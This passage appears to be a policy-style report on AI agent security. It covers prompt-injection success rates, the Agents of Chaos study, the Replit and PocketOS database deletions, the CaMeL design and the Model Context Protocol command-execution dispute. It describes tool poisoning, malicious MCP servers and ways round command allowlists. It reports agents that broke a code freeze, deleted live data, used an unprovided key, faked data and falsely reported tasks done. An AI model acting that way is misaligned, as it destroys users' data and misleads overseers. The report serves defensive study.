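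Anthropic measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow a planted instruction in four settings: coding, tool use, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing. It tested the public version of Fable 5.1 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 in place, which is close to what a customer gets. Separate results are useful because the rates can differ so much between settings that an average would mislead a business that uses the model in only one. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attempts worked in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards.

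Google DeepMind described its approach in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Its automated attackers repeatedly rewrite a planted text to make the model leak private details from a simulated user's conversation. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

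Other outside tests show much worse results than the developers' own. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight models as business agents in 147 scenarios with planted attacks, across seven industries. Every leading model they tested failed in most of the scenarios. Their employer, Alice, works on AI safety for businesses, and PromptArmor sells assessments of AI risk, so both have a commercial reason to publish alarming results. Developers have the opposite incentive, which is one reason to read results from both sides.

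### Can a deployer compare the models?

A deployer can use these figures to see whether one developer's models are improving, if the test stays the same. Ranking different developers' models is much harder because their results are measured differently. OpenAI's headline number is an average over single attempts by its own attacker, while Anthropic separates its results by setting and includes the effect of a fallback model. An attack success rate for 15 attempts will normally be higher than the rate for one attempt against the same model. Safeguards can also change a result a lot, and a deployer that rents only the model may not get all the safeguards in the developer's own products.

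Gray Swan's work comes closest to a common measure, since both Anthropic and OpenAI use it. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect injection, and in June it said that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The attacks in OpenAI's version came from a series of public competitions. Dziemian (2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and none of the models was immune. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States helped design the competition.

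A fair comparison would require running the same attacks on every model, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, proposes a similar method, based on a study of fourteen models, in which the attacks adapt and the tester isolates one variable at a time. Comparisons also go out of date quickly. By mid-November, Anthropic had issued a card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI had published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A deployer with a lot at stake would do better to attack its own agent, with its own tools connected, whenever it changes the model.

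### A small rate over many attempts

Attackers can try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt can still give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and about a 63% chance after 100. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, reaching a 50% chance takes about 330 attempts.

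A model can get a perfect score in testing and still be vulnerable. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in August, none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. By the same formula, if the true success rate had been 0.4% and the attempts were independent, all 720 would still have failed in about one in eighteen such evaluations. At that rate, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed.

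However, real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula usually overstates the danger of repetition. In the test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the success rate for one attempt was 17.8%, from which the formula predicts that about 79% of attacks will have succeeded after eight attempts. In the actual test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were nearly immune. If one of ten tasks always fails under attack and the other nine never do, the average attack success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a thousand.

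An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. But a deployer that notices a dozen suspicious emails from one sender can block the rest, and it has more chances to notice when the success rate is so low that an attacker needs hundreds of attempts.

Attackers can also repeat an attack across many victims. Anthropic points out that if an attack works, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. About 38 of a thousand such emails would succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate, and about two at Astra's. The lower rate is a large benefit to customers, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 88%.

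If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand agents, the outcomes may be far from independent, since the agents could be running the same model in similar harnesses. One well-written email might then fool nearly all of them, while most other emails fool none. The average number of victims over many campaigns would be the same as if the outcomes were independent, but the losses would be concentrated in a few campaigns. This hardly matters to a single deployer, but for a developer with thousands of business customers, one weakness could harm many of them on the same day.

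### Agents of Chaos

Success rates cover only the attacks that testers think to count. For a more open-ended test, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free harness that anyone can run, and gave them email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

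The resulting paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In one case an agent was supposed to keep a secret it had received by email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not, which would make it hard for an owner to discover the damage.

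Some attacks failed. The agents recognised that an injection broadcast to several of them violated policy, refused to help forge an email and rejected an attempt at manipulation. The study gives no overall success rate and could not have produced a meaningful one, because the researchers were looking for examples of what can go wrong.

Better models could have prevented some of these failures, but the people who set up the agents also left out many ordinary precautions. The agents could run any command on their virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit the files containing their own instructions, which the harness put back into the prompt on every turn. The researchers did keep the machines isolated, so the damage stayed inside the experiment. A business that copied the setup on an employee's computer would, by default, expose all the files and passwords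 on it.

Impersonation is a clear example of a problem that training cannot solve. A Discord display name does not prove who sent a message, so if the harness passes the model only that name, the model cannot be sure whether the sender is the owner or an impostor. Training it to be more suspicious would make it sometimes refuse the real owner. A deployer can fix this with an ordinary identity check before a message reaches the model. The developer of Kimi K2.5 faces a different problem. It can release a better version, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded, so each deployer has to replace its own.

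Agents can also cause harm, such as leaking a customer's records, when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of the relevant tests. Giving Astra a policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but did not reduce improper disclosures, which occurred in 4.5% of tests with the policy. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates do not describe normal use, but they are much higher than Astra's 0.21% on GPT-Red's attacks.

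### What a developer can reasonably owe

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully fixed. He advises organisations to make attacks less likely and to limit what a successful attack can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Google and Anthropic both accept that their defences are incomplete. They argue that lowering the rate of successful attacks still prevents losses, as the example of the thousand inboxes shows. Credit card companies have never eliminated fraud either, and people use cards because the losses are bearable. The comparison is fair for tasks where a single failure does little harm and somebody can reverse it.

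It works less well for the online shop in the hypothetical case, which stood to lose $2 million from one successful email. The expected loss per attack would be about $75,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%. At Astra's rate it would be about $4,200, which is still most of what the shop pays for the model in a month. The shop should prefer the better model, but it could save more by limiting how many customer records the agent can retrieve. Such a limit is a deterministic control, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs.

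Nobody knows how to build a useful model that no injection can fool, so it would make little sense to require one from developers. A duty of reasonable effort is more realistic, and the practices of 2026 suggest what it could include. A developer can train its models on current attacks and test them against people who adapt their attacks and use ones that were not in the training. It can publish results for each model it sells, including the cheaper ones and any fallback, along with the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards in use. It can warn customers when it learns that an older model is much weaker than they had reason to think. Only the developer can do most of this, because customers cannot see how a rented model was trained or change it.

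Publishing attack success rates may encourage developers to choose tests that make their models look good. Outside testing with attacks the developer has not seen would reduce that risk. Publication could also point criminals to the weakest model, though they can find that out by trying, and a rate does not reveal how to carry out an attack. The section on European Union law covers whether the law requires such disclosure. A customer would still have to decide whether the published rate is low enough for its own use, given the harm one successful attack would do.

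## Limits set outside the model: the Replit deletion and the CaMeL design

Whoever builds an agent can cap how many customer records it retrieves, and doesn't need the model developer's help to do so. Such limits also protect against accidents. In 2025 and 2026, several coding agents deleted their users' live data with no attacker involved, so a model that resisted every prompt injection could still have done the same.

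### Replit deletes a live database

Replit sells an online service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts day by day. He was delighted at first, but on 18 July he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports. The agent then deleted the app's production database, the live database that held its real records.

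The database covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results.

The agent could delete the live data because Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, and the agent had permission to change it. Lemkin's team had not realised this. The freeze existed only as text in the prompt, which may have made a forbidden change less likely but could not block one. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and he said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

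When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked, run commands without authorisation and "destroyed months of work in seconds", as Fortune (2025) reports. The app was only days old, so the confession itself was inaccurate. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that every version was gone. That answer could have done lasting damage, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation, and a model that lacks the facts will often produce a plausible answer.

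Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within 72 hours announced that Replit would give each app separate test and production databases, make restoring data easier, let the agent consult the documentation, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. This deterministic control would have prevented the deletion.

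The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, that column is also removed from the production database when the customer publishes the next version. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the customer's approval, so the last safeguard depends on the customer reading the warning. The separation also took time to reach every customer. In Replit's older system, a copied app kept the original app's database address, so both apps used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

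NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. A refund could cover the usage charges, but it could hardly make up for the hundred or more hours SaaStr had put into the project.

### PocketOS and the forgotten key

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* recounts the events as told by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when a login credential failed. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another. Apparently to fix the credential problem, it used the token to delete a storage volume containing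 the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, Railway's interface for other software, took effect immediately. Deleting the volume through the API also made the customer's backups appear to be gone.

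Crane said that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect cars. His company began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April Railway told him that it had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps its own backups at another site in case of disaster. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

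Crane had written safety rules into the project's settings and chosen what he considered the best model on sale. Like the code freeze, the rules were text for the model to read. When asked what had happened, the agent said it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it had been given. Such replies are poor evidence of the cause, because the model generates them after the event from the conversation, which here included an angry question.

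Other accidents have followed the same pattern. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a Windows feature that links one folder to another, so a program that empties the first can also empty the second. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that someone had given the agent access to the production server.

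### Who could have prevented the deletions

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Could have trained the model to respect a freeze more reliably and to admit when it did not know how recovery worked | Anthropic could have made the model less likely to use a key that nobody had given it for the task |
| Agent platform | Replit could have kept the agent out of the live database and enforced the freeze in software | Cursor could have confined the agent to the test environment or blocked destructive commands |
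| Hosting company | Replit filled this role too | Railway could have delayed deletions through the API and steered customers towards narrower tokens |
| Customer | SaaStr could have kept its own copy of the data, but had no way to enforce a freeze | PocketOS could have created a narrower token, stored it out of the agent's reach and kept backups elsewhere |
| Who made the known repairs | Replit | Railway |
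| Who bore the loss | SaaStr lost working time, and Replit promised a refund | PocketOS and its customers lost about three days of normal business |

The model developer could only have made the deletion less likely. That would have been worthwhile, but Railway's 48-hour delay now protects customers from mistakes by any model, a faulty script or a tired engineer. Adding the delay took little work because Railway had already built the same one for its website. PocketOS had more ways to protect itself than SaaStr did, though it would have needed to know that a key in an old file gave access to the whole account.

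Crane said he had contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and the coverage mentions no payment. Because Railway recovered the data, the two companies never had to settle who would pay for a permanent loss.

### Least privilege and separate systems

Unlike Replit, PocketOS had separated testing from live use, but a single key worked for both. Separation protects live data only if an agent working in the test environment has no credentials for the live one. Railway lets customers create a token for one project and restrict it to one environment. If the agent's token had been restricted to staging, its request to delete the production volume should have failed, whatever the agent's reasons.

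Least privilege is hard to apply because it requires knowing in advance which permissions a task needs. An agent fixing a bug may need to read a log one day and change a database the next, and a deployer that tires of adjusting permissions will be tempted to grant them all. The Frontier Model Forum describes a possible solution it calls adaptive least privilege, in which software grants the agent a permission when a step requires it and withdraws it straight afterwards. This is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning, because a person or program has to grant the access again each day.

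A limit can also look stricter than it is. In one of the products that Eykholt and colleagues tested at IBM, the developers let the agent run only commands on an approved list, which excluded those they considered dangerous. Some of the approved commands could start other programs, so the testers could still run whatever they liked. The developers had based the list partly on the commands their agent used most in benchmark tests, which is a reasonable way to find out what an agent needs but reveals little about what an attacker could do with it. A sandbox with no route to other systems is safer because the developers don't have to anticipate every use of every command.

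The other product was a platform where customers could build their own agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The testers found that programs on the platform could connect to any outside address and that files from earlier sessions stayed on the machines, where other users might reach them. Leaving security to customers makes sense only for the parts they control, and they could hardly have fixed either of these faults, because both were in computers that the platform ran.

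### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the advice about permissions into a rule of thumb in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or some other reliable check should validate what it does.

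The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property covers any change the agent can make, as well as ways of sending data out. The trifecta doesn't cover the fraudulent refund, but the rule does, because the agent reads a stranger's email, has access to a payment system and can move money.

The online shop's agent in the hypothetical case has all three properties, so following the rule would mean dividing the work. One agent could read the emails and draft replies without access to the customer database. Ordinary software could then look up only the sender's order, and an employee could approve refunds above a set amount. The shop would lose some of the convenience it bought the agent for.

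Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar scheme by Tim Kellogg, who gives each property a colour and forbids any agent to have all three. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, warns that the scheme depends on correct labels and that an attacker may tamper with a previously trustworthy source. An internal wiki, for example, may no longer be safe once a department lets contractors edit it. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. One that has no private data but reads strangers' comments and can post from the company's public account could publish whatever a stranger wants.

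Neither database deletion would have broken Meta's rule. Both agents had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but as far as anyone has reported, no untrusted text played a part. They therefore had only two of the properties Meta counts, and the rule would have allowed them to run unsupervised. The rule defends against attackers, so a business that relies on it alone has no protection against its own agent's mistakes.

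### CaMeL on an email task

Many useful agents need all three properties, such as an assistant that reads email, opens company files and sends replies. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a design for such agents called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which gives the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another.

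Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which several people can edit. The first model, the privileged one, sees the employee's request and a description of the tools but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

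```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes("Bob")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = open_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and fetches the notes itself. At the two lines marked "extract", it passes the notes to the second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an address. The privileged model does not receive that value either. It has already written the program, using a placeholder name for the address.

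Suppose someone has added a sentence to the notes telling any AI assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The sentence may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything. The interpreter runs only the five lines that the privileged model wrote before the notes were opened, and none of them forwards a mailbox.

The attacker can still try to corrupt a value. The planted sentence might say that Bob has a new address, which is really the attacker's, and the quarantined model might return it. This would have defeated the original Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL therefore attaches a tag, called a capability, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tag records where the value came from and who may read it. The address's tag shows that it came from the notes, and the document's tag lists the people who may open it.

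Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy, a short piece of code written by whoever built the agent. No model takes part in the check. A sensible policy for email would allow attachments to go only to people who already have permission to read them. The attacker's address is not on the document's list of permitted readers, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the employee to confirm it.

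The guarantee covers only what the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which puts designs of this kind into a formal language, gives an email example in which the policy requires the subject and body to come from trusted sources, so the injected text cannot change either one. The recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted label, but the policy does not check it, so the message goes out. It reaches the right person in the example, but an attacker who managed to change the address could have received it instead.

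### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. At a support desk, that difference would send about seven more requests in every hundred to a person. The gap may be wider on long tasks, because CaMeL plans everything in advance and the benchmark's tasks are fairly short.

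CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, because it runs two models and the privileged one has to rewrite programs that fail. If its bill rose in proportion, the online shop would pay about $108,000 a year on top of its present $60,000. CaMeL would be worth the extra money if it prevented one $2 million leak every 18 years. A limit on how many records the agent can look up costs almost nothing, so the shop should start with that and consider CaMeL for the remaining risk.

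Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A large company with security engineers can decide who may receive which documents, but a small shop that buys a ready-made agent would have to depend on the platform to supply sensible rules. CaMeL is built around the model and does not require retraining, so the model developer does not have to do anything. Red Hat argues that the people who design an agent should make these decisions, because they know how far to trust each source of text and the people who train the model do not.

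A simpler related design, which Red Hat calls type-directed privilege separation, doesn't need to track values. Models without privileges read the untrusted text and can pass on only fixed types of data, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list, with no free text. An injected instruction can't get through a field that accepts only a date. But the builder has to design the fields separately for each application, and the agent sometimes fails at its task because the fields left out information it needed.

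### What gets past CaMeL

Some tasks do not fit the design at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to jobs in which the untrusted text itself specifies the steps, such as installing software from its README. The privileged model cannot write the program in advance because it is not allowed to read the README, and if the builder lets it read the file, the protection is lost.

False information is another problem. If an email contains a lie, a summary of it may repeat the lie. If a customer falsely tells a shop that a parcel never arrived, the quarantined model will correctly report the complaint. The policy can check that the order belongs to the sender and that the refund is below a limit, but it cannot check whether the parcel arrived. Human staff have the same difficulty, and shops generally treat such false claims as ordinary fraud.

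Information can also leak without any forbidden action. Suppose a program opens an outside web page only if a private file contains a certain word. The page's owner can learn whether the file contains that word by checking whether the program visited. CaMeL has a stricter mode that tracks such dependencies, and *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that controlling an agent's tool calls is different from controlling everything an outsider might observe.

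CaMeL might not have saved either database. It assumes that the user's request and the privileged model's program are trustworthy, so if that model misunderstands the request and writes code that deletes a volume, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids it. With CaMeL, Replit could at least have written the code freeze as a policy, and the interpreter would have refused every change until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

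### The successors of 2026

Later designs have tried to extend CaMeL to tasks it handles badly, such as operating a computer through its screen, where the next click normally depends on what the last one revealed. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the trusted model plans the whole task beforehand, with branches for the different screens the agent might meet, so text on a web page cannot add a new step. An attacker who controls part of the screen may still push the agent onto the wrong branch, for instance by making one button look like another, so this version also needs further checks.

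CaMeL applies its policies when the program is about to use a tool, and by then earlier steps may already have taken effect. An agent might cancel a customer's old booking and then be blocked by policy from making the new one. *CaMeLoT* addresses this by adding temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check the plan before running it. These rules can forbid one event from preceding another, such as a payment before an approval, or require that an event eventually happen, such as a new booking or a refund after every cancellation.

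*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines systems in which several agents work together. In its example, an attacker plants an injection in a database that one agent reads. If that agent then sends a message to a second agent, the second may treat it as a request from a trusted agent, and the attacker's words enter the input that CaMeL reserves for the user. To prevent this, the tags have to be sent with the message. This is easier when one company runs all the agents than when they belong to different businesses, which would have to trust each other's tags.

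### Asking a person to approve

When an action breaks a CaMeL policy, the interpreter can ask the user to confirm it. The Rule of Two also relies on human supervision when an agent needs all three properties, and Replit relies on the customer to approve changes before they reach live data. These safeguards therefore depend largely on whether people read what they approve.

The evidence suggests that users often don't read an agent's requests carefully before approving them. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, though they probably had less to lose than the owner of a live database. Even careful reading would not always help, since an attacker can hide instructions from the reviewer, as Eykholt and colleagues did. They conclude that user approval is "not a reliable security boundary". The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell agents, concedes that some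 users "passively click through" and that approval may then create only an illusion of oversight.

Inattention is understandable when requests are frequent. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, a person who gives each request ten seconds will spend more than half an hour on them, and nearly all the requests will be harmless. The Forum adds that reviewing each output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel. A stricter CaMeL policy stops more attacks but requires more approvals, and people are likely to read each request less closely as the number grows.

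An approval step works only if the software that performs the action enforces it. No one approved the destructive command in either deletion. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without permission, but that instruction was also just text in the prompt. Railway's website required confirmation when people deleted a whole project, but its API would delete a volume for any program with a valid key, without confirmation.

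Approval is more useful when an agent asks rarely and the question is clear. Ordinary software can write the question from the command itself, for instance "delete the live database and all its backups", since a description by the model could repeat an attacker's wording. For deletions, a delay is often better than a question. Railway's present rule gives customers 48 hours to notice that something has gone wrong, so they don't have to spot the danger in a line of code beforehand. A shop could also hold large refunds for a day. Delay helps less against exfiltration, because the theft may look like ordinary traffic and nobody can retrieve the data once it has left, so the software has to block the transfer before it happens.

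## Weaknesses that suppliers call expected behaviour: the Model Context Protocol dispute

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway protected all its customers by changing its own software. But suppliers do not always accept that they are responsible for fixing a problem. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security published what it considered a critical weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic created for linking models to tools. Anthropic had told the firm that the software was working as intended. Several other suppliers gave similar answers, which left the makers of individual products to protect themselves.

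### How an agent learns about a tool

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. Despite the name, it often runs on the user's own computer. The harness contains an MCP client, which connects to the server and passes on the model's requests. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives the example of an assistant that plans a trip abroad, using separate tools to find the nearest international airport, look up visa rules and recommend flights. Because the tools all follow one standard, a developer can add another without writing a new connector. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the agency now calls it the de facto standard.

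The client gets a list of tools from each server, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The harness puts all this into the prompt, and the model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to request. So text written by the server's author reaches the model before the agent has used the tool.

An attacker can exploit this with a technique called tool poisoning. Suppose a weather tool's description includes an instruction to first read the user's saved passwords and send them with the city name. A model that follows the description will send the passwords to the tool's author. This is indirect prompt injection, but it comes from a tool that the user installed and probably thinks of as a weather service. Users rarely see the full description.

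### Tools that turn malicious

A tool can also pass inspection and change later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server controlled by the researchers. The second server gave a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new description made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The trusted server worked as intended, and the user had no reason to check the second server again after approving it.

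A client can defend against this by storing the approved description and asking for approval again if it changes, which programmers call pinning. This control is deterministic and easy to implement, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp, the connector that began copying every email to its publisher, because a tool's code can change while its description stays the same. If the server runs locally, the deployer can also pin the code version and review each update. The owner of a remote server can change the code at any time without the deployer seeing it.

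Marketplaces for MCP servers do little screening. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to eleven of them, and nine accepted it. The NSA also warns that an attacker can give a tool the same name as a trusted one, causing some software to load the wrong tool.

### The command that runs before the check

OX Security's main complaint concerned how a client starts a local server. The MCP project supplies software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code that developers build into their products. A developer who wants to start a local server gives the SDK a command, as in this example from OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*:

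```
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

This tells the SDK to run a program called myapp.py and exchange text with it through stdio, the standard channels that programs on one computer use to communicate. The SDK will run whatever command it receives. If the command deletes every file on the computer, the SDK will run it and report an error only afterwards, when no MCP server answers.

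The command is dangerous only when someone other than the product's developer can choose it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways this happened.

Some products let anyone who could reach their settings page add a server by typing in a command. LangFlow, IBM's tool for building agents, gave every visitor a session token without requiring a login. OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet, and a stranger could have taken over any that were vulnerable.

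Other products hid the option without disabling it. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote MCP servers on its web page, but its backend still accepted local ones. The researchers used this to run commands on Letta's live system by altering a request before it reached the backend.

Flowise and Upsonic had tried to prevent the attack by allowing only a few approved commands, including npx, a common program for downloading and running other programs. OX Security got around the restriction by using npx to run the forbidden command. Eykholt and colleagues had bypassed a list of approved commands at IBM in much the same way.

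The last route used prompt injection. Windsurf, a programming tool with a built-in agent, keeps its list of MCP servers in a file that the agent can edit. In OX Security's attack, a programmer copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website. When Windsurf visits the site, the site sends it different text, which makes the agent add a malicious server to the file. The server's command then runs without approval. OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, but unlike the victim of EchoLeak, the programmer first has to copy a stranger's prompt.

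OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives the scale in its title. The download figure is a poor measure of risk, since a product is safe from this attack if its developer set the command in advance. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, breaks the figure down into 73 million downloads of MCP's Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP both use the SDK, so the total may count some installations twice. The 200,000 servers are an estimate, of which OX Security confirmed 7,374 as vulnerable and open to the internet. Its strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms with real users. OX Security sells software that detects this weakness, but repairs to the affected products confirm that the problem was real.

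### How the suppliers answered

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this account comes from OX Security and that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected". Anthropic later updated its security documentation to warn developers to use local servers with caution, but did not change the code. It did not object to OX Security publishing the findings.

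Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a client and a local server may run on the same computer with the same privileges, so the SDK does not try to protect either from the other. A malicious server that someone has started can already run any code. The project accepts reports of other flaws in the specification or the SDKs, such as login bypasses, leaked access tokens and one customer's data reaching another customer.

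This reasoning is sound for a user who installs a bad server. It fits LangFlow less well, because a stranger should never have been able to start a program on that computer by typing in a command. Anthropic could reply that LangFlow gave the stranger this power and that MCP only carried out the instruction. That view is consistent with an earlier case, in which MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, accepted unverified input that let attackers run commands. OX Security counts this as the same underlying weakness, but the maintainers of MCP Inspector fixed it in the application itself, in version 0.14.1.

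Other suppliers agreed with Anthropic. LangChain, which makes a popular kit for building agents, said the application's author must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP said the MCP specification required starting a program. Amazon and NVIDIA also rejected reports about their MCP software. Some suppliers pointed out that they ran the commands in a sandbox. OX Security accepts that this protects other users' data but says an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic.

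### Who made the repairs

Because the SDK did not change, each product needed its own fix. The table shows the status OX Security recorded for some of these products.

| Product | Who could run commands | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | Repaired in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | Anyone who altered a request | Repaired on its own website |
| Letta | A logged-in user who altered a request | Repaired on its own website |
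| Upsonic | A user who got around the approved list | Added a warning in version 0.72.0 |
| LangFlow | Any visitor | Acknowledged the report after two months |
| Windsurf | The author of a web page the agent read | No repair listed |
| Agent Zero | Anyone who could reach the settings | No repair listed |

OX Security's main report lists ten entries in the public register of software flaws. It marks three as patched, one as having a warning and six only as reported. Most of the listed products had no known fix when the report was published, more than three months after OX Security first contacted Anthropic. Some of the six flaws marked only as reported may have been fixed since.

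The repairs at Letta and DocsGPT protected people who used those companies' websites. Both companies also offer software that customers can download and run themselves, and OX Security still listed those versions as vulnerable, so deployers running their own copies remained exposed.

Calling a weakness expected behaviour also makes it harder to track. The NSA advises organisations to watch the public register for flaws in MCP software. Behaviour the supplier intends normally gets no entry there, so deployers have to learn about it from the entries for individual affected products. OX Security found five earlier entries, for products including Cursor and LibreChat, in which different researchers had separately reported the same kind of weakness.

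### The July 2026 revision

The MCP project published a new version of the standard on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no limit on the commands that start local servers and no requirement to pin tool descriptions. Clients may now keep a copy of a server's tool list for a period set by the server. This reduces traffic, but the server can still change its descriptions when the period ends.

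The revision did improve security elsewhere. For example, a client must now check which login service sent it an authorisation code, if the service identifies itself. This helps prevent an attacker who controls one login service from obtaining a code issued by another. The maintainers were also willing to break existing products, and removed the opening exchange between client and server to make large services easier to run. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) calls the version the largest revision since launch. The maintainers said they did not intend such breaks to be the norm, and promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

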